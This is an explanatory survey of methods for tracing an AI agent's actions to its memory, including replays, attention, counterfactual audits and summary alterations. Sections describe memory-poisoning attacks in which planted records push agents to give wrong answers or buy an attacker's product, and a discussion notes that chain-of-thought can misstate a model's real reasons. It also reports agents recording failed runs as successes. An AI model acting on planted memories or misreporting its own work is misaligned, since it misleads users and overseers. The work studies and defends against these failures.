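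Later work has looked for other ways to reduce computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by scoring large sections before individual sentences and by using a smaller model to discard unpromising parts. The smaller model makes the calculation faster but less accurate. Scoring whole sections could reveal the influence of duplicates in the same section, since they would be removed together, but duplicates in different sections would still mask each other's influence.

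### Signals from inside the model

An investigator with access to the model's internal values can also look at attention from the original run, without deleting anything. The reliability of attention varies between models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that total attention to a sentence did almost as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Measuring attention in only selected parts of the model may give a clearer signal. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that focus on useful memories. Attention heads are the separate units that calculate attention. Using examples where they already knew which passage the agent needed, the researchers ranked heads by how much they attended to that passage and kept the top five. When they disabled the highest-ranked heads, agents lost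 most of the improvement from memory on simulated household and science tasks. Disabling random heads had little effect.

The researchers also divided each retrieved memory into steps and ranked the steps by the attention they received from these heads. Removing the top 20% clearly reduced performance, while removing the bottom 20% had little effect. The test used one model with 7 billion weights. Because it measured average success, it doesn't show that the most attended step caused a particular action.

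Attention scores also reveal little about what the agent took from a memory. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug, and the selected heads attended strongly to the step in memory that described heating one. The agent mistakenly opened the microwave, which was the wrong action in this simulation. Hong and colleagues blame a misleading phrase in the memory about opening the microwave. The attention scores showed them where to look, but they had to read the text to find the likely cause.

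### Tracing harmful behaviour to an entry

Security researchers use similar methods to find memories that an attacker has planted. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful action that someone has already noticed. It deletes each retrieved memory from the store in turn, replays the task, and checks whether the harm disappears. This needs only a yes-or-no judgement of harm, so it works with closed models. Each harmful event requires one replay per retrieved memory. A second score measures whether a memory contradicts others on similar subjects, and *MemAudit* removes the memories with the highest combined scores.

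They tested it on an attack in which an ordinary user plants false records through conversation. In one setting, the records made an agent give wrong answers to questions that contained the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy the attacker's chosen product when a customer wanted a toothbrush. The attacks succeeded in 50% to 83% of attempts, depending on the model and the task. After the researchers removed the memories ranked highest by replay alone, 28% to 48% of attempts still succeeded. When they ranked the memories by both scores instead, the success rate fell to zero in five of the six tests. For the sixth, question answering with DeepSeek, the paper reports a rate of 10% in most places and 0% in one.

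The combined result depends heavily on how much weight each score gets. Replay counted for 60% of the total. When it counted for 40% or 80% instead, between 19% and 40% of attacks succeeded, so anyone who adopted the tool would have to check the weighting on their own agent.

The method failed when planted records made up about a quarter of the store. Attacks on the shopping agent then succeeded in 80% to 87% of attempts, as often as before the audit. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one planted record does little when others support the same behaviour, which is the same problem as in the example of the two refund entries. The planted records also agree with one another, so the second score no longer singles them out. Deleting a record may make matters worse if the memory that moves up to replace it is also planted.

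Pan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to stand in for live replays. It estimates whether neutralising a memory would change the agent's action, stop an attack, prevent a policy violation or rescue a failed task. Running the model and rewriting suspect memories adds about 1.5 seconds to a task, while replaying every memory directly takes roughly 20 times as long.

The predictions are better than those of large general-purpose models but still contain many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless memories, the model finds between 48% and 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the benchmark and the agent. On one benchmark, about 4% of memories were harmful for an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, and the model found 55% of them. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 harmful and 96 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

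That can be good enough for defence, because the software rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it, so a false alarm may do little harm. In one test, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. If either of two planted records is enough to cause an attack, neutralising either one alone leaves the attack in place, so neither record is labelled as a contributor in the training data. The prediction model then learns to let both through.

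## Checking that the memory guided the choice

Replays and attribution scores can show that the two refund entries made the refund more likely, and roughly how much each contributed. But the manager still can't tell whether the agent issued the refund because earlier customers had been pleased with theirs, since an entry can change an action in ways that have little to do with what it records.

### Effects that the content does not support

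An entry may distract the agent. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), a study of conversational agents, found that memories with similar but incorrect content made replies clearly less accurate and less relevant. Entries can also alter the style of a reply. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for a gift for a cat, and remembered preferences make words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, so the reply shifts towards a party theme. In one setting of that study, people correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for language models. Entries can also change when the agent acts. For example, the refund entries might lead it to pay before opening a tracking page that it would otherwise have opened first.

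An agent's choice is hardest to explain when a memory entry pushes it towards an option that the entry gives no reason to choose. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories from a user's private life and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to decide how thoroughly to validate a large product catalogue before merging it. The reading habit is no reason to choose "quick" over "comprehensive". Yet across 105 scenarios, memories of this kind moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of the same length and format.

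These rates show that the effect can happen but not how often it does, because a language model had rewritten the scenarios over several rounds to make the effect as strong as possible. The researchers also found that in one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the memories shifted internal activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed, thrift or a similar trait. When they pushed the activations back, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 affected tool calls.

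If someone explained the quick validation by citing the user's reading habits, a replay would support the claim, because the agent chooses differently without that memory. But a reader would probably conclude that the user wanted a quick check of the catalogue, which nothing in the memory supports.

### Two pasts that lead to the same present

Zhang and colleagues built a test for this problem, the Counterfactual Memory Audit, and applied it to robots. In a task called Put Back, a robot lifts a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then, both trays are empty and nothing the robot can see shows where the block came from, so it needs its memory to determine which tray is correct.

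The researchers create two histories, one for each tray, using only movements that belong to the task. The robot's software updates its memory as usual during each history. Both histories end in the same situation, and the researchers check that the camera images, joint positions, instruction, controller state and clocks are identical. If anything differs, they discard the pair without looking at what the robot would have done. They then query the policy, the trained program that chooses the robot's movements, once with each memory, using the same random seed both times.

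The test scores both saved actions in two worlds, one where the block came from the first tray and one where it came from the second. The policy receives no information about which world is being used. If memory guides the robot, each action should score higher in the world that matches the memory that produced it.

The audit has four levels. Sensitivity measures how much the action differs between the two memories, whatever the direction. Choice measures whether each action moves toward the tray that its memory supports. Value measures whether the matching memory brings the block closer to the right tray than the other memory does. Reliability counts the pairs in which both memories lead to the right choice under every seed tested.

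For the second level, each decision scores +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is ambiguous, meaning that the robot favours neither tray clearly. The average of these scores is called $F$. It equals the correct rate minus the wrong rate, and since the wrong rate is whatever remains after the other two,

$$F = p_{\text{correct}} - (1 - p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{ambiguous}}) = 2p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{ambiguous}} - 1.$$

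If 60% of decisions are correct and 10% are ambiguous, 30% are wrong and $F$ is 0.30. A score of zero can come from random guessing, always choosing the same tray, or never choosing, so $F$ is hard to interpret without the rates of correct, wrong and ambiguous decisions.

### What the audit found

The table shows the results for one robot policy at two decisions. The second decision comes from a task called Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical-looking blocks among three trays.

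| Level | Put Back | Later decision in Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Action changed in all 64 pairs | Action changed in all 24 pairs |
| Choice | 72.9% correct, $F$ = 0.53 | 50% correct, $F$ = 0 |
| Value (normalised progress) | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Reliability | 20 of 64 pairs | 0 of 24 pairs |

At the Swap decision, both memories in each pair led the robot to the same tray, so it was right with one and wrong with the other. Its movements changed by an average of 0.059, slightly more than the 0.054 in Put Back. Anyone who measured only how strongly memory affected the action would have rated Swap at least as highly as Put Back.

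In Put Back, memory guided most choices. A pair counted as reliable only if the robot made all six decisions correctly, one for each combination of two memories and three seeds. Failures were concentrated at one of the four tray positions, where the robot chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% at the others. The 73% average is therefore well below the rate at three positions and far above the rate at the fourth. Position was not varied experimentally, so the reason for the difficulty at that position is unknown.

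The same policy had completed Put Back in all 20 of its qualifying runs and Swap in 19 of 20. A robot can correct a bad move later in the run, so overall success doesn't show that memory guided each decision. The researchers also could not reproduce their Swap pairs exactly in ordinary runs, so the robot may rarely face the situation where it failed.

A policy might also respond to an accidental feature of a history, such as the route the robot's arm took. To check this in Put Back, Zhang and colleagues made two versions of each history with different detours. The robot chose correctly 75.3% of the time with one detour and 75.7% with the other, so it was responding to the block's origin, not the route.

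The audit gave weaker results on a physical two-armed robot, for which the researchers had retrained the policy. In 32 attempts at Put Back, the robot completed the manipulation nine times, but used the wrong tray in five of those. It made no recognisable choice in 19 attempts. Changing the random seed altered its joint movements almost nine times as much as changing its memory did. There were only eight pairs of histories, and the labels came from the robot's operators, so these results are a rough indication at most.

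### Replacing and restoring a memory

Zhang and colleagues also changed memories during ordinary runs, where the content had a strong effect. At a fixed point in Put Back, they replaced the robot's stored history with either a reconstruction of its own history or one from a run with a different target. With the robot's own history, one policy succeeded in all 48 continuations and another in 47 of 48. With the history from the other run, both policies failed in all 48 continuations, each time heading for that run's target.

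A damaged or missing memory could also make a robot fail, but it would not send the robot consistently to one particular wrong tray. In a separate comparison, replacing one policy's history made it move first towards the substituted target 58 to 67 percentage points more often than erasing the history did.

These tests also showed that memory's influence can take time to appear. When the researchers made the replacement early in the task, the policy's next set of movements favoured neither tray in any run, but the robot went on to choose the tray in its memory every time. A test that stopped after those first movements would have missed the influence.

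In another experiment, the researchers erased the memory partway through 36 runs of Swap, and only six succeeded. Restoring a single 4,096-byte component of the original memory raised the number to 20, an improvement of 38.9 percentage points. Rebuilding the whole memory also gave 20 successes, compared with 26 when the memory was left intact.

The robot needed its memory to complete Swap, but the memory did not guide its choice at the audited decision, where both memories led to the same tray. The same could be true of the shop's agent, so evidence that memory improves the agent's work overall doesn't establish that memory was its reason for a particular refund.

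### Two customers with the same message

To apply the audit to a text agent, the shop needs a case where the right action depends on the past. Suppose two customers each write, "My kettle arrived cracked. Please sort it out the usual way." One has twice asked for a refund when something broke, and the other has twice asked for a replacement. The orders, prices and stock are identical, and the system prompt allows both remedies and directs the agent to follow the customer's known preference. The shop runs the agent 50 times with each history and gets these invented results:

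| Customer's history | Refund | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for refunds | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| Asked for replacements | 20 | 26 | 4 |

The agent made the right choice in 60 of 100 runs and chose neither remedy in 10, so $F$ is 0.30. Memory guided it to some extent, but it also leaned towards refunds. It was right in 68% of runs for the first customer and only 52% for the second. If it had issued a refund in all 100 runs and let memory change only the wording of its apology, its replies would still have depended on memory, but $F$ would have been zero.

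To measure sensitivity, the shop can compare tool calls, or check whether replies differ more between the two histories than between repeated runs with one history. To measure value, it could estimate the cost of each mistake, such as the postage on an unwanted replacement.

To measure reliability, the shop has to repeat the test with many pairs of customers and report how many times it ran each pair. An agent with an independent 95% chance of being right in each run would pass six runs in a row for about 74% of pairs, but 20 in a row for only about 36%. The shop should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the earlier broken item was a lamp or a toaster.

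*APeB* (2026) applied part of this design to shopping data. In each of 500 sessions, it kept the customer's query and the list of products fixed, and compared a model's accuracy with no history, with the customer's own history, and with an equally long history from someone else. An answer was correct if the model preferred the product the customer had bought over a tempting alternative. The customer's own history raised accuracy substantially, while the other person's history left it close to its level with no history, which shows that the content of the history mattered. But *APeB* scored every answer against the original customer's purchase, so it doesn't show whether the substituted history led the model to what the other person would have bought.

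The shop could also use the same random draws for both histories, as the robot audit does. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a precise rule for doing this with text. An alternative word can't replace the original if the change of input makes the original more probable relative to that alternative. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared random numbers to compare two models. The shop could do the same for two memories if it controls how the model samples its words.

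### Old and new values in tool calls

Mishra and Mishra's tests trace a remembered value into a tool call, and they can also show which part of a memory guided the agent. In the hardest tasks of their benchmark, MERIT, the agent may retrieve both the original value and the revised one. Suppose the agreed refund was 12 euros and the user later changed it to 15. If the agent pays 12, the amount clearly came from memory, but the agent followed the outdated entry.

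Agents that had received the current value often failed to act on it, and the recordings suggest why. When the context contained both the old and the current value, the memory system supplied no dates or sources, and agents sometimes averaged the two, asked the user or picked the old one. In tasks that required several facts, agents tended to act on the facts worded most like the request.

With a memory system that searches for similar text, three models completed between 30% and 95% of the revised-value tasks, depending on the model and the kind of work. One of them completed 45%, 90% and 75% of the tasks in three customer-support sets generated with different seeds. With memory systems that overwrite old facts or rewrite a summary after each session, completion rates were between 70% and 100%. The conflict between old and new entries therefore probably caused many of the failures.

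MERIT also includes a control in which the agent receives full transcripts of the earlier sessions. The three main models completed every revised-value task when given these transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% in customer support, the only area where MERIT tested it, because it sometimes declined to pay a remembered amount. It questioned where the amount had come from, so memory may well have guided those refusals.

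Another problem in early trials was that some agents paid the refund in the session where the user had only agreed on the amount, which made the later session look like a success. Mishra and Mishra now give credit only if the required change happens during the session they are testing.

The shop could turn the revised-value task into a test with two pasts by reversing the order of the amounts. In the first history the refund changes from 12 euros to 15, and in the second it changes from 15 to 12. An agent that follows the latest agreement pays 15 euros in the first and 12 in the second. An agent that always pays the larger amount would pass the first and fail the second.

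### How long a diversion lasts

An agent may follow a misleading memory for one step and then correct itself, or that first step may determine the rest of the run. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) proposes a framework called Entry–Propagation–Recovery to distinguish these cases. Entry is the point where memory first changes an action, propagation is the spread of that change to later steps, and recovery is a return to a correct path.

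The tested agents carry out tasks on websites. Each agent attempted a task without memory and then with a memory containing helpful advice, plausible but wrong advice, or advice for another task on the same site. The advice was visible only at the first step, at every step, or from the third step onwards. In one refund task, the wrong advice was to click a prominent orange "Refund" button straight away, although the agent should first choose where to send the money.

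A changed first action doesn't prove that the agent followed the advice, so a second language model judged whether the action carried out the advice's first step. On a set of 77 tasks, five models followed the wrong advice 63% to 72% of the time. When they did, they completed only 17% to 31% of the tasks. Completion rates fell more for stronger models because they would otherwise have completed more tasks. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. Only the two strongest models had losses clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers had also selected these tasks because memory affected their outcomes in earlier runs, which exaggerates the effect.

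They therefore built 231 longer tasks without this selection. Wrong advice that stayed visible lowered the success rate by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points across four models, while unrelated advice changed it by at most 2.6 points.

The unrelated advice is the closest parallel to the robot's decision in Swap. Chen and colleagues compared runs step by step for three models. The advice changed the course of 65% to 80% of these runs, but success stayed close to its level without memory. Some of the changes could be numerical noise, since the researchers ran each task only once without memory, though they consider such noise negligible.

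Wrong advice did more harm when it was shown repeatedly. For Qwen3.5-27B on the 77 tasks, showing it at every step did about 2.4 times as much damage as showing it only at the first step. On tasks of only two or three steps, it had little effect.

On the longer tasks, 45% to 61% of runs with wrong advice eventually returned to actions like those the agent had taken without memory, but only 1.3% of runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues explain that early mistakes, such as submitting the wrong form, often can't be undone. That is probably part of the reason, but these models completed only 11% to 23% of the tasks without memory, so many agents returned to a path that would have failed anyway.

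The shop can use the same approach to test whether the refund entries kept influencing its agent after the first reading. In one set of runs, the agent would see the entries only at the call that first received them, while in another it would also see them at every later call. Similar refund rates in both sets would suggest that the first reading was enough, perhaps because the agent wrote a plan and then followed it. Xu and colleagues note that MERIT and Entry–Propagation–Recovery need known answers or extra controlled runs, so neither works on an ordinary recording alone.

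### What does not carry over from robots to text

A robot's memory in these experiments is separate from its camera images and instructions, so the researchers could swap the memory and leave everything else identical. A text agent, however, reads its memory in the same context as its other input. Two histories may differ in length or tone as well as in the fact being tested, and their position in the context also matters. When Chen and colleagues moved helpful advice from the system prompt to the end of each page description, its benefit to Qwen3.5-27B fell from 30.7 to 14.7 percentage points. The two histories should therefore have the same format and length and appear in the same place.

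The right answer is also less certain in text. The block indisputably came from one particular tray, but a customer who twice asked for a refund may want a replacement this time, so the shop has to decide what each history supports before it sees any results. A text agent can also ask the customer which remedy she prefers. Asking would count as ambiguous in the robot audit, although it may be the best action. The shop should report such questions separately, because an agent that always asks would get an $F$ of zero.

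An agent can usually learn more from the current situation than it could from two empty trays. The customer with the late parcel asked where it was, and that question alone is a good reason to open the tracking page. If the agent opens the page with both histories, the audit can't show whether it ignored its memory or sensibly gave more weight to the question. The robot results don't help to estimate how common either is, because they come from only two policies and a few tasks.

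The shop can still build a version of the test for the refund its manager asked about. Each history would contain one refund and one tracking update for a late parcel. In the first, the customer gave the refund five points and the tracking update one, and in the second the ratings are swapped. Since both histories contain the same tool calls, copying a past call can't by itself explain a difference in the agent's behavior. If the agent issues more refunds with the first history and opens the tracking page more often with the second, the ratings are guiding it. If it issues refunds equally often with both, the shop has no evidence that customers' past satisfaction was the reason for the refund.

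## Summaries and lessons that the agent writes for itself

A condensed memory is a model's interpretation of past events, and it may be wrong. Yet if the agent issues a refund for a late parcel after reading the memory "Customers rate refunds highly", someone will probably cite that memory as the reason.

### How a run becomes a lesson

In *ExpeL* (2023), an early design, the agent first attempts a set of practice tasks and saves both the successful and the failed runs. A model then reads these runs and extracts insights that should hold across tasks. For each new task, the agent receives the insights along with the successful runs that most resemble that task.

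ReasoningBank, a later system, writes lessons while the agent is in use. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a model first judges whether the agent succeeded at a task. A model then turns the run into memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice. The agent receives the three most relevant items with its next task.

A text this short has to leave things out. "Customers rate refunds highly" doesn't mention the broken and wrong goods, so it seems to cover late parcels too. Later revisions can add further errors. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, lists three: changing an old entry wrongly, failing to add new information, and keeping versions that contradict each other. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) reports that agents can treat their memory as accurate without checking it, so the agent may not notice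 any of these errors.

### A guessed cause recorded as a fact

Suppose the agent answered a question about a late parcel with a tracking link, and the customer rated the answer one point without a comment. A model reviews the conversation and writes, "The attempt failed because the agent did not offer a refund." The record shows a low rating and no refund, but not that the missing refund caused the low rating. The customer may have disliked the agent's tone, or the link may have been broken. The word "because" implies that a refund would have earned a better rating. Nobody tested that claim, but it looks like an observation once it is stored.

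Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, try to stop such guesses before they reach memory. They divide an agent's reasoning into steps $s_1, \dots, s_L$ and give each a support score $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1, based on the task, the earlier steps and the evidence available at that point. The share of unsupported steps is

$$U = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[\Gamma(s_l) < \epsilon],$$

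where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the score is below the threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.5. Their system writes several lines of reasoning, audits two of them, and repairs only the steps that fail. It repeats this for up to ten rounds before the agent acts on the result or saves it. In one example, the agent estimates that an arena has 3,700 seats because similar arenas have 3,500 to 4,000. The audit rejects the estimate, and the agent has to find a source that states the number.

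Yuan and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The full system answered 43.7% of the questions exactly right, and the audit flagged 9% of its reasoning steps. Without the auditing component, accuracy was 43.8%, but 27% of steps were flagged. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is fit to store. The comparison is biased towards the full system, because the same kind of audit guides its repairs and measures the result. They did not test whether unsupported steps, once stored, change what an agent does later.

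Even the label "success" or "failure" on a run may be a guess. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* describes agents that carry out a task, summarise the result and decide what to remember. Such an agent can make a mistake and still save the run as a success if its account is consistent.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples seems to contain a wrong label. A user of a simulated online shop asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. In one run, the agent reports $2,126.32 for an order dated October 2022. In another, it reports $365.42 for order 170. The evaluation marks the first run as a failure and the second as a success. But a different example in the same appendix dates order 170 to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. A system that learned from these labels would draw its advice from the wrong run.

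### Who said what

Summaries can also lose track of whose view they record. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on simulated workplace conversations among many people. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 43.2% using the original messages and beat the other four systems. On questions about decisions that the group had changed, no system exceeded 27.1%.

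The search did not find the message that contained the answer for 41% to 79% of the questions, depending on the system. Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems lost information about who was speaking and how the discussion was structured when they wrote the memories. The scores are low partly because the test included only questions that a baseline agent with a search tool had failed to answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote the memories, and a stronger model might lose less information.

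In the shop, a warehouse manager might write in the staff channel that she would refund late parcels, and the finance manager might object. If the agent summarises this as "The team prefers to refund late parcels", it may follow a policy that the team never adopted. Summaries can misattribute customers' preferences too. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems sometimes recorded another person's preference as their own user's, and that agents' later choices followed it. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) keeps the original words, linked to their source, beside its summaries, so an investigator can check a summary if the system identified the speakers correctly.

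### Two checks on one sentence

If the manager is told that the agent issued the refund because it had learned that an earlier attempt failed for lack of one, she needs to check two things separately, since either can be true without the other: whether the earlier attempt failed for that reason, and whether the lesson led the agent to issue this refund.

| | The lesson made the refund more likely | The lesson had no effect |
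|---|---|---|
| **True of the earlier conversation** | The agent applied a sound lesson, though perhaps to the wrong customer | The lesson is good history, but the refund has another cause |
| **False of the earlier conversation** | The lesson is a real cause, and the shop should correct it | Correcting the lesson won't stop the refunds |

To check the first claim, the shop needs the original record of the earlier conversation. If it has a realistic simulated customer, it can also repeat that conversation, offer a refund, and see whether the rating improves. If the shop deleted the record after writing the lesson, it may have no way to check this claim. To check the second claim, the shop needs to repeat the present decision with the lesson altered.

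### Altering raw runs and summaries

Zhao and colleagues applied the second check to four memory systems: ExpeL, ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a compact collection of tips, partial solutions and code. Teams of agents share G-Memory, which holds reference runs that people selected, runs recorded during use, and insights drawn from past work. In these tests, ReasoningBank gave the agent only condensed memory, while the other three also provided raw runs.

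The nine test environments were four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of mathematical problems, two collections of website tasks, and a simulated household that the agent controls through text. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models, of which six were closed and seven were versions of Qwen3, an open model. They give the correct number in their abstract but write 10 in their description of the set-up, which lists all 13.

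The researchers altered each kind of memory in several ways:

| Alteration | Raw runs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the introductory line, delete the steps | Keep the introductory line, delete the advice |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Substitute runs from unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
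| Corrupt | – | Damage key words or phrases |
| Filler | – | Replace the text with meaningless symbols |

In some tests, they also removed the whole section of the input, including its introductory line.

On most tasks, altering the raw runs made agents do much worse, while altering the summaries made little difference. In the next table, this contrast is largest in the household tests with G-Memory. It is almost absent in the question-answering tests with ExpeL, which used two sets of 100 questions that combine facts from several sources.

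| System and model | Test | Original memory | Raw runs altered | Summaries altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | Household tasks | 78.4% | 47.8% (irrelevant reference runs) | 77.6% (filler) |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62% | 63–65% | 63–65% |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 48% | 43–47% | 44–47% |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60% | 55–60% | 56–60% |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 37% | 41–42% | 34–44% |

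Newer models gave similar results. With GPT-5.2, G-Memory's success rate on the household tasks fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps of its recorded runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL answered 53% of the HotpotQA questions with its original memory and between 47% and 56% with altered summaries. Six versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, all depended more on raw runs than on summaries, although the larger ones should have written better summaries.

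*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* also finds raw runs useful. Agents that saved their own successful runs raised their success rate on the same household simulation from 73% to 89%.

### Useful without being read

The content of the summaries also had little effect in ReasoningBank, whose agents received no raw runs. This suggests that the earlier result was not due only to the more informative raw runs beside the summaries. Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on four groups of website tasks, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the summaries lowered the success rate in every group, but replacing them with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better.

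The summaries were therefore useful, but apparently not because of their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from the presence of any text, or from its style. For example, a heading that labels the text as past experience might make a model plan more carefully. Whatever the reason, comparing an agent that has a lesson with one that has none doesn't show that the advice mattered. If the shop's refund rate falls when the shop deletes "Customers rate refunds highly" but stays high when it replaces that lesson with filler, customers' ratings don't explain the refunds.

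### Three proposed causes

The first cause Zhao and colleagues propose is that summaries are often vague or don't fit the current task. They examined website tasks where the agent succeeded without summaries but failed with them, and sorted the failures by whether the agent was distracted from its goal, relied on wrong assumptions about the page, or drew a conclusion too early. Distraction accounted for 79% of these failures when Qwen3-32B did shopping tasks, and early conclusions accounted for half when Gemini 2.5 Flash did map tasks.

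In one case, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the search and saw unrelated products. Following a lesson about incomplete search results, it told the user that none of them were Anker chargers. Without the summaries, it typed the same words, pressed Enter and found the chargers.

These failures support the claim that summaries can mislead agents. But they are poor evidence that agents ignore summaries, because a summary can only mislead an agent if it affects what the agent does.

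The second proposed cause is a bias in the model towards recent text. The researchers applied a gradient-based attribution score to Qwen3 models and found that summaries contributed little to the output, raw runs contributed moderately, and the current run dominated the later layers. But they scored only the input just before the agent's final action, so any earlier step prompted by a lesson would count as part of the current run.

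The third is that some tasks don't require memory. On the two sets of questions in the table above, altering the raw runs did no more consistent harm than altering the summaries, probably because the models already knew enough to answer. With only 100 questions in each set, differences of a few points could also be due to chance. On two sets of harder questions, one in graduate-level science and one in physics and engineering, the contrast between raw and condensed memory also disappeared, but there the agent was about equally sensitive to changes in either kind.

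### What a steady success rate can hide

In the household tests with Qwen3-235B, the rates of 78.4% and 77.6% correspond to 105 and 104 successes in 134 tasks. The two versions could have anywhere from 75 to 104 successes in common, so the outcome could have changed in as few as 1 task or as many as 59. The agent may also have taken different actions in tasks that succeeded both times.

The website tests suggest that many outcomes did change. Of 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to have failed 31 with summaries that it completed without them, a total inferred from the percentages of the three kinds of failure. Since the summaries raised the overall success rate, more than 31 tasks must have gone from failure to success. Some of these changes are surely due to chance, and only repeated runs with the same summaries would show how many. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* reports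 that gains from memory shrink when researchers repeat the runs and shuffle the order of the tasks.

Having summaries can change an agent's individual actions. In the case of the order cancelled in 2022, the agent with summaries noted that one summary advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and it didn't open them. The agent without summaries opened them. One pair of runs can't prove that the advice caused the difference, but this case is a good candidate for an investigator to replay.

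Success rates may also miss changes in how carefully an agent behaves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience being mainly about completing tasks. The shop's agent could learn to finish conversations quickly and stop checking who is asking for money, while its average ratings stay the same.

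The alterations to the summaries may also have been too mild. In the published example of a corrupted summary, error tags replace a few words, but the advice to look up the exact name when search results conflict is still legible. An agent that follows the damaged version may simply have understood it. The irrelevant summary contains harmless remarks about literature and art, whereas the irrelevant raw run shows the agent answering a question about a singer's father by searching for two mathematicians and replying "yes". Such an example could do harm, so part of the contrast between raw runs and summaries may come from the alterations themselves.

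None of the alterations systematically replaced good advice with its opposite. Chen and colleagues came closer to this in the website experiments described earlier, where agents usually followed plausible but wrong advice. Agents evidently read some condensed advice, particularly when it names a concrete first step.

The shop can test its own lesson by counting refunds instead of successful conversations. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 32 of 50 runs with the lesson "Customers with late parcels prefer refunds", in 30 of 50 with filler, and in 10 of 50 with "Customers with late parcels prefer tracking updates" (these numbers are invented). The drop to 10 shows that the agent follows such lessons, which the comparison with filler alone would not reveal. But the agent usually issues a refund even with filler, so the original lesson explains little of the refund, even if it accurately summarizes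 what customers prefer.

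## Comparing the agent's stated reason with its behaviour

The shop's manager could also ask the agent why it issued the refund, or read what it wrote beforehand. The stated reason may be correct, but that reason is another output of the model, so she has to test it against what the agent does, as she would test an auditor's guess.

### Before the action, afterwards, or by citation

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Before the refund, the agent might write, "Earlier customers liked their goodwill refunds, so I'll issue one." It can also explain the refund afterwards, when the manager asks. Or it can cite a memory entry, such as by putting the number of the broken-parcel case in its note on the refund.

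Reasoning written before the refund call is in the context when the model writes the call, so it can affect the call, but it can still give the wrong reason. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt, then write an argument for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, while the text describes something other than that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a reader can't see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activations, which found that some models had settled on an answer early and kept writing as if they were still deciding.

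The log may not contain the agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls AI providers offer, OpenAI's interface returned only summaries of its models' reasoning in May 2026. Anthropic's interface could return the reasoning, a summary or nothing, and it returned nothing by default for the Fable and Mythos models. A summary might omit the only remark about past refunds.

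When the agent explains a refund afterwards, the explanation comes from a new model call, so it can't have caused the refund. The model reads the conversation and infers a likely reason, much as an outsider would. If the software has since removed the memory entries or the earlier reasoning, the model has less evidence than the auditor.

People's stated reasons can also differ from the causes of their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked. In another, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Most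 could still recall the word pairs, but they said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box.

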